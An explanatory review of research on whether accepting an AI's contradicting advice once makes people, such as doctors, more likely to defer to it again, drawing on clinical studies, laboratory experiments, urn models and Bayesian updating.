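# How a first accepted AI override shifts later human deference

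## What counts as accepting an AI override

People increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI), and the advice sometimes contradicts what they had already decided. Suppose an emergency doctor has examined a patient and plans to send him home. Software that analyzes his hospital record estimates a higher risk than she did and recommends admission. She reconsiders and admits him. Researchers have studied such cases since at least the early 1990s, when they gave pilots in a simulator an automated checklist that was wrong. Experiments on AI advice now cover medical images and hotel reviews, among other things. Most of this work asks whether people give way at the right times. Less of it asks whether giving way once makes the doctor, or the hospital that employs her, more likely to do so again, and the everyday words for describing this are imprecise.

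In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) built a computer simulation of a case very close to this one. They trained a model on emergency visit records from two American hospitals to predict which departing patients would return within 30 days. A simulated doctor who accepted the model's warning admitted the patient instead of discharging him. The simulated doctors could defer to the model only when it the took the more serious view of the patient, because earlier research had found clinicians reluctant, for medico-legal reasons, to dismiss a warning of severe harm. This is a modelling assumption, not an observation of real doctors, but it highlights that admission is the cautious choice in the example. If a doctor wrongly accepts advice to admit, the hospital wastes a bed, but if she wrongly accepts advice to discharge, the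 patient may die. Her readiness to accept advice to admit is therefore poor evidence that she would accept advice to discharge.

### Who overrides whom

"Override" usually refers to a human overruling a machine. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) quotes Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which users must be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" what a system produces. Hospitals use the word the same way. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, the UC Davis medical center does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study.

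The doctor who admitted her patient, by contrast, let the software override her. An *accepted override* occurs when an AI contradicts a view that a person held, or would have held, and the person lets the AI's view stand. A *refusal* occurs when the person keeps their own decision against the AI. By these definitions, the medication figures are refusal rates, and they are useful evidence against the idea that clinicians defer to software by default.

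### Switching, letting stand and approving

Unlike people in many other cases, the doctor already had a plan when the software recommended something different. Only *contradicting advice*, meaning AI advice that differs from the person's own first choice, shows whether the person deferred to the AI. If the software had recommended discharge, she would have discharged the patient, and nobody could have told whether she was following the software or her own judgment.

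Sometimes the AI acts and a person only has the chance to stop it. Shared CAIRE, a research project on medical AI, assessed systems that deal with patients outside the consultation room and have a clinician approve or veto their decisions afterwards. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has very little time to do so. A person who lets such an action stand may agree with it, may not have noticed it, or may have run out of time. Lee and See describe in *Trust in Automation* (2004) how the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their account doesn't indicate that the crew had a contrary view to give up.

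In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish people who follow an automated cue without looking at readily available evidence against it from people who know of the evidence and follow the cue anyway. They treat the first as something like negligence and reserve "deference" for the second. This distinction is hard to find in data. In the simulator study from the 1990s, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist. The percentages alone do not separate pilots who read the instruments and shut down the engine anyway from pilots who never looked.

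A person can also approve an AI's action without having any prior view, as when a programming assistant asks permission to run a command its user has never thought about. The user consents, but the AI has not displaced a judgment. Even when the person does have a view, the click may not show whether they changed it. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI system checks clinicians' notes and plans during the visit and shows its most serious warnings in a red pop-up. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians must acknowledge the pop-up before they can continue, but still make the final decision. The acknowledgement shows that the warning appeared, but researchers would have to compare the plan before and after it to know whether the clinician gave way.

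When a person drops their own view for an AI's contradicting advice, the switch shows deference directly because both views are on record. Letting an AI's action stand or approving its request can also count as accepting an override, but only with separate evidence of what the person would have decided alone.

A clinician's switch to the AI's diagnosis can be rough evidence of an accepted override. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images unaided, then diagnose the same images three months later, in a new order and with the AI's diagnosis shown. The unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 pairs of readings, and in 395 of those (79.2%) the later diagnosis matched the AI's. The rate was 65.8% for professors, 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents.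 Over three months, however, clinicians may also change their diagnoses for reasons unrelated to the AI. In 33 other readings, a clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the readers' own variability. The same variability presumably explains some of the 395 apparent acceptances.

### Trust is not reliance

None of this depends on what the doctor thinks of the software. *Trust* is a person's belief or attitude about how well the AI will perform. *Reliance* is whether the person acts on the AI's output, and *deference* is reliance against one's own judgment. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance for automation in general. They argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

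People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it, according to earlier findings noted in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. If doctors reported more trust in a survey after a first acceptance, that would therefore be weak evidence of whether they will defer again.

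Reliance can also come from a rule, whatever the person at the bedside thinks of the AI. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) recounts the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. An AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, and refused. A physician then ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding volume. If Hart had complied, a record of the visit would have shown a nurse following an AI, though he would have been obeying a colleague and a protocol. The hospital's deference to the AI lay largely in that protocol, adopted before the patient arrived. An institution that defers once by adopting such a rule can bind its staff in many later cases.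 A rule or setting that goes further and lets the AI act in later cases without asking again is a *standing permission*.

*Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Accepting an override is therefore overreliance only if the AI is wrong. In the ear study, the final diagnosis was correct in 379 of the 395 acceptances, so the clinicians were nearly always right to accept.

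### How experiments catch a person giving way

The standard experiment recreates the doctor's situation in a repeatable form. A participant looks at a case and records a choice, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final choice. Psychologists developed this procedure for human advisers and call it the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people sort good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence.

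Some experiments add a fourth step, *outcome feedback*, in which participants learn after deciding whether the AI's answer or their own was right. A participant who gets this feedback and accepts another override may simply have learned that the AI is good. Without feedback, that explanation is much less plausible, so any effect of the first acceptance on the next would need another explanation.

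*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a participant's first choice and the AI's advice agree. But Raees and Papangelis describe an older scoring method, still used in 10 of their 22 studies, that counts a participant as overreliant whenever the AI and the final answer are both wrong, even if the participant had made the same mistake unaided. Excluding the cases of agreement leaves four outcomes for a yes-or-no decision.

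| First choice | AI advice | Final choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted override, correct |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Refusal, underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted override, overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Refusal, correct |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned these outcomes into two rates. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often people kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. The researchers tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews and none afterwards. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

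Participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. When the advice was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer 71.9% of the time, so they switched in 28.1% of cases, almost exactly the same rate as for good advice. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize bad advice. A simpler interpretation is that these participants kept their own answer about seven times in ten, whether the advice was right or wrong.

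Making people commit to an answer before they see advice may itself change what they do. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that it can reduce overreliance, but possibly increase underreliance. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how often people give way in workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. A decision can also become harder to reverse once it has been shared. During testing at Penda, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by the time a warning came and found it uncomfortable to change them, so the designers moved the checks earlier in the visit.

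Over longer periods, the clinician's first choice changes too. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the AI's initial response was a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during their study, as clinicians learned to avoid triggering the warnings. This probably improved care. But as clinicians adopt the AI's standards, it contradicts them less often, so the number of accepted overrides can fall while the AI's influence grows.

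### Three strengths of the claim

The suspicion that one acceptance leads to another can mean several things, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that acceptances come in runs, so a person who has just accepted an override is more likely than average to accept the next one. To establish this, researchers need little more than the order of each person's decisions over a series of cases in which the AI contradicts them. But runs can occur even if no acceptance ever causes another. *Differences between people*, meaning lasting variation in how readily individuals follow an AI, produce runs on their own. In the ear study, the senior residents accepted 84.0% of contradicting diagnoses and the professors 65.8%. In the pooled data, an acceptance therefore raises the chance that the person is a resident, who is more likely to accept again.

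A stronger claim is that one acceptance causes later ones. The *carry-over effect*, which economists call state dependence, is the change in later acceptances caused by an earlier one. Evidence for it must show that the same person would have refused more often later if she had refused the first time, which requires random assignment or a statistical model that accounts for differences between people. A *slippery-slope argument* opposes a step on the grounds that it makes a worse step more likely, so it requires at least a carry-over effect. If acceptances cluster without causing one another, preventing a doctor from accepting one override won't make her less likely to accept the next.

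The strongest claim, and the one that worries people, is that accepting one override leads people to defer to the AI more than its record justifies, in cases with higher stakes. A carry-over effect alone would not establish this. The AI in the ear study was right on 95 of the 100 images for the main diagnosis, while the junior residents working alone were right 54.4% of the time. A resident who gave way once, learned that the AI had been right, and then gave way more readily would have learned something true about the AI. To show unjustified deference, researchers must know how accurate the AI is on the later cases and what the person had reason to believe about it, and then find that the person follows it more than that record supports. Following bad advice must also do more harm in the later cases, so a doctor accepting "discharge" after accepting "admit" would be stronger evidence than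 the same doctor accepting "admit" a hundred more times.

Few existing experiments come close to testing experienced professionals making high-stakes decisions. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct answer. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and the reviewers found that research had mostly measured one-off interactions and seldom tracked reliance over time. Evidence from such studies can bear on runs and, with the right design, on carry-over effects. Applying it to a doctor's later, riskier decisions also requires assuming that experienced professionals treating a patient respond to an earlier acceptance much as lay participants do when judging hotel reviews for small payments.

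## Separating the effect of one acceptance from differences between people

A hospital that logged every case in which its software contradicted a doctor would probably find that acceptances come in runs. This could happen because accepting one override makes a doctor more likely to accept the next, or because some doctors are consistently more likely to accept overrides than others. Either could produce exactly the same log, so the log alone may not be enough to distinguish them.

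### An urn and a population

In a simple Pólya urn model, a doctor decides by drawing from an urn that starts with one ball marked "accept" and one marked "refuse". Each time the AI contradicts her, she draws a ball at random, acts on it, puts it back and adds another of the same kind. The chance that she accepts the first override is 1/2. If she does, the urn then holds two "accept" balls and one "refuse" ball, so the chance that she accepts the second is 2/3. If she refuses the first, that chance is 1/3. All the doctors in this model start out identical, and the runs come entirely from the carry-over effect.

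Now suppose there is no carry-over effect. Each doctor has a fixed acceptance rate, p, and the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that a randomly chosen doctor accepts the first override is the average of p, which is 1/2. The chance that she accepts the first two is the average of p², which is 1/3. The chance that a doctor who accepts the first override also accepts the second is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, just as in the urn.

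The two models also match beyond the second case. After k acceptances in n cases, the chance of accepting the next override is (k + 1)/(n + 2) in both. For example, the sequence accept, accept, refuse has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 in the urn. In the population, its probability is the average of p²(1 − p), which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Every other sequence matches as well, so a longer log would not help tell the models apart. Heckman (1981) noted in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* that any urn that gains the same number of balls whichever kind comes up has a matching population with fixed rates.

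The order of decisions carries no information in a Pólya urn, so accept, accept, refuse is exactly as likely as refuse, accept, accept. Sequences with this property are called exchangeable. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the Pólya urn as an example and cites a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. The theorem implies that any exchangeable series of yes-or-no decisions that could continue indefinitely can be described as coming from a person with a fixed acceptance rate, where rates vary between people. So if the order of a doctor's decisions carries no information, her log is always compatible with the view that doctors simply differ in how often they accept.

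Random assignment can distinguish the urn model from the population model. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each doctor accepts or refuses the first override, then lets the doctor decide on the second. In the urn model, the assigned response adds a ball just as a chosen one would, so doctors assigned to accept the first override are more likely to accept the second. In the population model, the coin toss is unrelated to a doctor's acceptance rate, so both groups contain the same mixture of doctors and accept the second override half the time.

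| First response | Chance of accepting the second: urn | Chance of accepting the second: population |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to accept | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chose to refuse | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Assigned to accept | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Assigned to refuse | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The more people differ in how often they accept, the more their acceptances cluster. If each person's rate is fixed, a first acceptance raises the chance of a second by the variance of the rates divided by their mean. For the even spread, this is 1/12 divided by 1/2, or 1/6, which raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3. The increase would be much smaller in a department split evenly between professors and senior residents who accepted at the rates from the ear study (65.8% and 84.0%) and did not otherwise differ. There, a first acceptance would raise the chance of a second only from 74.9% to 76.0%. Strong runs of acceptances therefore require either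 a carry-over effect or much larger differences between people than those between ranks.

### Other ways to get a run

Heckman studied why married women who worked in one year were likely to work in the next. He called the dependence "true" if an otherwise identical woman who had not worked would have behaved differently later, and "spurious" if past work only reflected lasting differences between women. He compared this to a dispute among economists about unemployment. Some held that a spell without work damages a person's later prospects, so a temporary jobs policy would have lasting benefits. Others held that some workers are more prone to unemployment, so the benefits would end with the policy. It is uncertain for the same reason whether a rule that stops doctors from accepting a first override would have lasting effects.

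Heckman used urns to describe several further possibilities, two of which matter here. In one, a person adds "accept" balls during a run of acceptances but removes them all at the first refusal. Earlier acceptances do affect later decisions in this case, but only until the person refuses once, so it is weak support for a slippery-slope argument. In the other, the urn's contents change over time for reasons unrelated to what the person draws. A doctor might accept more advice during a week of night shifts because she is tired, and less the week after. Her acceptances would then predict her decisions the next day better than her decisions the next month. This can look like an effect of recent acceptances even though they did not influence her later decisions.

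The usual statistical remedy is to give each person her own baseline, so that she is compared with herself. If a regression gives everyone the same baseline, lasting differences between people will look like an effect of past behavior, because the people who accept readily now are mostly those who accepted readily before. Heckman found that estimates with poor controls for such differences greatly overstated the effect of past employment. With better controls, past work still mattered for women aged 45 to 59, but only weakly for younger women.

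This remedy understates carry-over when the series is short, because each acceptance counts toward the person's total and leaves slightly fewer for her other cases. With only two usable decisions per person, as Heckman noted, the simplest version of the estimate can never be positive, even if the true effect is. The record should also start with each person's first decision using the AI. If a hospital starts its log a year after installing the software, the first acceptance in the log is not the doctor's first, and her baseline may already reflect earlier ones.

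The most serious weakness of comparing people with themselves here is that it cannot detect the carry-over in a Pólya urn. The first few draws change the mix of balls in the urn much more than later draws do, so a doctor whose decisions followed this pattern would settle into a nearly constant acceptance rate. A regression would treat that rate as her personal baseline. If a first acceptance shaped a doctor's decisions for years, the method would therefore classify its effect as a difference between people. The method can still detect carry-over in which the latest decision affects the next one.

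### Eighty-eight players of rock-paper-scissors

Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, recorded enough decisions per person to make such comparisons. In a university laboratory, 176 people, most of them students, played four sets of 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In one set, half the players received advice from an algorithm while playing against the other half, who received none. An advised player made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept her choice or switched. After each round she could see how her final choice had done and how the option she had passed over would have done.

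No advice can help against an opponent who plays at random, but people rarely play randomly. Many repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost. The algorithm came from a programming contest, and the researchers trained it on about 10,000 rounds against human subjects to exploit such habits. Consistently taking its advice gave players a small advantage, raising their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cutting their chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%.

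Overall, players refused contradicting advice 50.2% of the time. When the algorithm contradicted them in two consecutive rounds, players who had accepted the first time refused the second time in 26.0% of cases, compared with 71.9% for those who had refused the first time. The difference is 46 percentage points, whereas it is 33 in both the urn and the evenly spread population.

Differences between people probably explain much of this, but they would have to be extreme to explain all of it. If each player had a fixed refusal rate, those rates would need to be spread more widely than an even distribution from 0 to 1, with many players refusing almost always or almost never. When Gill and colleagues split the players at the median, the half that refused less rejected 19.8% of all advice and the other half 50.9%, which is roughly the split that an even spread of refusal rates on contradicting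 advice would produce. The gap between the two halves also grew during the game, whereas fixed rates would have kept it constant. Something was therefore changing the players' behavior, though it may have been what they learned from their results.

How often players refused depended strongly on the outcome of the previous round. The table shows the refusal rates, again using only pairs of rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the player in both rounds.

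| Outcome of the previous round | Refused next, after accepting | Refused next, after refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |
| All outcomes | 26.0% | 71.9% |

Players were most likely to repeat an acceptance after a win, less likely after a draw, and least likely after a loss. They repeated a refusal just as often after a draw as after a win, and noticeably less often only after a loss. Across all outcomes, they repeated an acceptance 74.0% of the time and a refusal 71.9% of the time. If these rates reflect a carry-over effect at all, it was about as strong for players who began by refusing as for those who began by accepting.

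### Comparing players with themselves

Gill and colleagues then ran regressions that gave each player her own baseline. The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of refusing (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting), so an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. The reference point is a round in which the player accepted the advice and drew.

Relative to that baseline, refusing and winning raised the log-odds of refusing in the next round by 0.57, and refusing and drawing raised them by 0.55. Refusing and losing made no clear difference (−0.12). Accepting and winning lowered the log-odds of refusing by 0.37, while accepting and losing raised them by 0.22. These figures include advice that matched the player's first choice. With only contradicting advice, the pattern was the same but stronger, at 0.94 for refusing and winning and 0.95 for refusing and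 drawing.

When advice contradicts a player's own move, she can learn from a draw whether the advice was better or worse. In each round one of the three moves wins, one draws and one loses, so if her final choice draws, the option she passed over must have won or lost. A further regression accounted for these missed outcomes. Even after refusing, drawing and seeing that the algorithm's move would have won, a player was more likely to refuse again than after accepting and drawing (0.80).

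Players were similarly lenient after losses. After accepting and losing, they became clearly more likely to refuse only if their own first choice would have won. After refusing and losing, they remained more likely to refuse than after accepting and drawing (0.49), but this increase disappeared if the algorithm's move would have won. Gill and colleagues conclude that players judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves.

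The published percentages and regressions allow a rough estimate of how much of the raw persistence remains when each player is compared with herself. For each outcome, the next table gives the log-odds of refusing after a refusal minus the log-odds of refusing after an acceptance. The raw figure comes from the pooled percentages and the within-player figure from the regressions. Both use all advice, because the published figures for contradicting advice cover different sets of rounds. The lower half of the table comes from another set of 50 rounds, in which all 176 participants received advice and played against a copy of the algorithm.

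| Opponent | Previous outcome | Raw | Within-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Win | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| Human | Draw | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Human | Loss | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| Algorithm | Win | 1.33 | 0.70 |
| Algorithm | Draw | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Algorithm | Loss | 0.29 | −0.32 |

After draws against a human opponent, persistence falls from about 1.19 to 0.55, and the drop is close to 0.6 in every row. Lasting differences between players would produce this pattern, because they are present in every round and should inflate persistence by a similar amount whatever the last result was. The remaining persistence depends heavily on that result. After a loss it is negative, meaning players tended to switch away from the response that had just failed.

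This comparison is crude. The regressions adjust for the round number and leave out the few players who never refused, and their within-person log-odds are not on quite the same scale as log-odds calculated from pooled percentages. The understatement in short series also affects the comparison, probably by about 0.1 over 50 rounds. That is small next to 0.55 but as large as the entire estimate for draws against the algorithm. The table also counts as acceptances the rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the player, so it is only indirect evidence about overrides.

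The part that disappears is also not necessarily due to differences that existed before the experiment. If a player's first few responses had a lasting effect on her, as in the Pólya urn, that effect would be counted in her baseline. The part that remains is not all carry-over either. A player might refuse several times in a row because she is confident in her reading of the opponent, then lose that confidence, without any one refusal causing the next.

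The experiment gives little reason to think that a hospital could solve the problem by adjusting for what it knows about its doctors, such as their rank or experience with software. With human opponents, players who said they were more familiar with algorithms refused less, as did those with more experience of online strategy games, while personality traits and scores from earlier sets made no clear difference. When the opponent was the algorithm, familiarity and gaming experience no longer predicted refusal, and players who had earlier scored well against it without advice refused more. A hospital therefore could not assume that the characteristics that predicted refusal in one use of an AI would predict it in another.

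Against the algorithm, players refused 61.3% of contradicting advice. A draw after refusing no longer had the same effect as a win, and a loss after accepting no longer made refusal clearly more likely. Gill and colleagues suggest that players saw less point in advice that could only put them level with their opponent. The lower half of the table includes the same 88 people playing the same game in the same laboratory, so the persistence after draws is probably not a general feature of how people respond to algorithms.

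This game differs considerably from a doctor's decision. Only three of the 50 rounds counted toward a player's pay, at two euros for a win and one for a draw. Based on the study's win and loss rates, always taking the algorithm's advice would have earned a player about 27 cents more on average. Players immediately learned how both options had done, while a doctor who admits a patient usually never finds out what would have happened at home. So much feedback makes it hard to separate the effect of accepting the advice from the effect of seeing it succeed or fail, which updates players' beliefs about the AI.

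The analysis also pools the rounds, so the 26.0% figure averages over every step between consecutive rounds, from round 1 to round 50, and does not isolate the first acceptance. For about half of the players, the first acceptance came even earlier, because they had already played the advised set against the algorithm. The study therefore shows how one decision relates to the next in a long series, but its published results cannot show whether the first acceptance affects later decisions differently from other acceptances.

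### Experiments that come close

Other studies have followed people over a series of cases, but many do not control the earlier response. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, examines how trust affects reliance over a sequence of problems. Participants learn whether each decision was right and then rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If high ratings precede acceptances, trust may have caused the acceptances, or the participant may be generally well disposed toward AI and so give high ratings and accept a lot of advice. The correlation therefore cannot isolate a carry-over effect.

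Some researchers have randomized what happens early in a series. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied how often an AI assistant argued for the right answer. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with the assistant, one at a time. When participants received feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of distinguishing the two. However, participants still decided for themselves whether to accept the assistant's first piece of contradicting advice.

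When participants received no feedback, Jones and colleagues found no systematic change in reliance from one conversation to the next. There could still have been a carry-over effect, because such an effect can leave the average unchanged. In the Pólya urn, the average acceptance rate stays at 1/2 because refusals reinforce themselves as much as acceptances do. It would rise only if acceptances reinforced themselves more strongly, for instance if a doctor added a ball after accepting but none after refusing. A flat average is therefore evidence against a one-way shift toward deference, at least over five conversations. The rock-paper-scissors players did not drift toward deference over 50 rounds either. They refused 49.0% of contradicting advice in the first half and 51.3% in the second.

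*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) came closer by randomizing how often the model disagreed with people early on. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones on which people in a pilot study had been confident and had mostly agreed. Depending on the group, the model gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Participants never learned which answers were right. In ten further cases, which were the same for everyone, they relied more on the model if it had agreed with them more often earlier.

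In the 40% group, the model would have contradicted a typical participant in 11 or 12 of the 20 cases, compared with no more than about four in the 100% group. The people with the most opportunities to accept an override therefore relied on the model least. Accepting an override may still have made later acceptance more likely, but if so, being contradicted so often reduced reliance by more. Doctors who accept an override should be compared with doctors who were contradicted and refused, because doctors whom the AI never contradicted have had a different experience of it.

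In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, also without feedback. Each decision had two good answers and two or three bad ones. In two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random, one group saw a recommendation for a good answer they had not picked, while the other saw a message that no advice was available. Both groups then received advice that contradicted their choices on the last two decisions.

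Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% accepted this later advice in the group that had always received recommendations, compared with 53.3% in the group whose AI had sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Extra contradictions appear to have made confident people less willing to accept the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment. But one group had been told to expect advice every time, and the other only when the AI's input would be beneficial, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the number of contradictions. As in the other studies, participants also chose freely whether to accept the first override.

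### An experiment that could settle it

No published experiment appears to have randomized the first acceptance itself. This is partly because an acceptance is a person's own decision, so a researcher cannot simply assign it. A researcher could use the coin toss from the urn example to make half the participants follow the AI on the first case and half keep their own answer. But a doctor who follows the AI because of a coin toss has not given up her view. If people defer again because they like to be consistent with their own choices, a forced acceptance might have no effect where a free one would.

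A better approach is to leave the choice free and randomly vary how easy it is to accept. When the AI first contradicts a participant, the final screen could preselect the AI's answer for half the participants and their own answer for the other half. Everyone could change the selection with a click. Suppose that 70% of the first group and 30% of the second accept this first override, and that 54% and 50% accept the next one, with nothing preselected. Preselecting the AI's answer instead of the participant's has then raised first acceptances by 40 percentage points and second acceptances by 4. Dividing 4 by 40 gives an estimate that accepting the first override raises the chance of accepting the second by 10 percentage points, among people whose first response depended on which answer was preselected.

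This calculation assumes that the nudge affects the second decision only by changing the first. A more persuasive explanation from the AI would violate this, because it could improve the participant's opinion of the AI whether or not she accepted the override. Giving one group an easier first case would probably violate it too, because Lu and Yin's participants reacted strongly to disagreement on cases they felt sure about. A preselected answer seems safer, though participants might take it as a sign of what the researchers want.

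The first contradicted case should be the same for everyone, and nobody should learn how it turned out, so that participants who accept learn nothing about the AI that the others don't. Problems with two good answers, like those Wolczynski and colleagues used, would work well because the AI can contradict any participant without giving bad advice. A difference between the two nudged groups could mean that accepting increases deference or that refusing reduces it. A third group that skips the first contradiction would help to interpret this difference. In the Pólya urn, this group would accept half the time, compared with 2/3 of the time for those assigned to accept and 1/3 for those assigned to refuse. In practice, the third group would also differ in not having been contradicted before, so it could not settle the question alone.

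Researchers would then need to follow participants through a series of cases in which the AI contradicts them, including some after their next refusal, to see whether the effect lasts or one refusal erases it. To test the strongest version of the worry, the later cases would need higher stakes, and the AI would have to be wrong in some of them. Parallel groups that receive feedback could show how much learning adds to the effect.

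Such an experiment would need about 2,400 people in each of the two nudged groups to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference in the example, if it measured one later decision per person. About 30 per group would be enough if researchers could assign acceptance directly and the effect were as strong as in the Pólya urn. Few studies could recruit several thousand doctors who had never used a given system, but a hospital chain introducing new software would already have them. It could vary the preselected answer the first time the software's answer differed from each doctor's, provided it did so only for decisions where either answer was safe.

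## Learning about the AI from the outcome of an accepted override

A doctor who accepts an override and then sees the patient do well has learned something about the software. This is probably the most ordinary reason to accept another override, and it can be a good one. Whether it leads her to defer too much depends on how much she concludes from one case and on what she gets to see afterwards.

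### How much one outcome should count

Suppose a doctor believes that the software is right in 70% of the cases where it contradicts her. A standard formula, the Beta-Bernoulli rule, gives the belief she should hold after seeing some results. Call her starting belief p, and let S be the number of past cases her opinion is worth. Her new belief, known as the posterior mean, should be

(S × p + successes) / (S + trials).

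If S is 10, she reasons as if she had already seen ten cases and the software had been right in seven. One success raises her belief to 8/11, or 0.727, and one failure lowers it to 7/11, or 0.636. If S is 2, one success raises it to 0.80 and one failure lowers it to 0.467. The Pólya urn uses the same arithmetic, with p = 1/2 and S = 2, but its balls represent the doctor's own acceptances rather than the software's successes.

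A first outcome should move her more than a later one. With S = 2, a failure in the first case lowers her belief by 23 percentage points. If she instead sees the software get 14 of 20 cases right, her belief is still 0.70, but one more failure lowers it by only 3 points.

The order of the outcomes does not affect her final estimate, because the formula contains only the number of successes and the number of trials. With nine successes and one failure, she ends at 0.867 whether the failure comes first or last. An early failure lowers her estimate more at the time, but later cases reduce its weight until it counts no more than any other failure. Studies that vary when errors occur test whether people behave this way.

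The doctor should not expect accepting an override to make her more trusting on average. With S = 10, she expects a 70% chance that her belief will rise to 0.727 and a 30% chance that it will fall to 0.636, which averages to 0.70, her current estimate. Her belief will tend to rise only if the software is better than she thought, and in that case the rise is justified.

Learning also counts as a carry-over effect only if accepting the override changes what she learns. If she would find out whether the software was right even after refusing, she would learn the same thing without accepting. She might well accept the next override because of the result, but her first acceptance would not be the cause.

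### How people respond to successes and failures

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changed after each outcome. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture from the set. Participants chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and chose again. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then learned whether their final answer was correct, and because there were only two pictures to choose from, they could always work out whether the aid had been right. After this feedback, they rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

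| Aid's contradicting advice | Response | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | +1.9 |
| Right | Refused | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Accepted | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Refused | −3.7 |

When the aid was right, accepting its advice did not clearly raise trust more than refusing it did, since the 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. When the aid was wrong, people who had accepted its advice clearly lost more trust than people who had refused it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same mistake in both cases and only the participant's final result differed. At these rates of gain and loss, accepting overrides would raise trust on average only if the aid were right in more than about 72% of them.

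Failures changed trust more than successes did, as in earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a bias, but the Beta-Bernoulli rule predicts a similar asymmetry. Under that rule, someone who expects the aid to be right 70% of the time should react 2.3 times as strongly to a failure as to a success, because the failure is more surprising. In the table, the ratio is 2.6 for accepted overrides and 2.3 for refusals. Participants' average final trust ranged from 57 to 82 across groups, so the rule could account for much of the asymmetry. This comparison is only approximate because a trust rating is not a probability.

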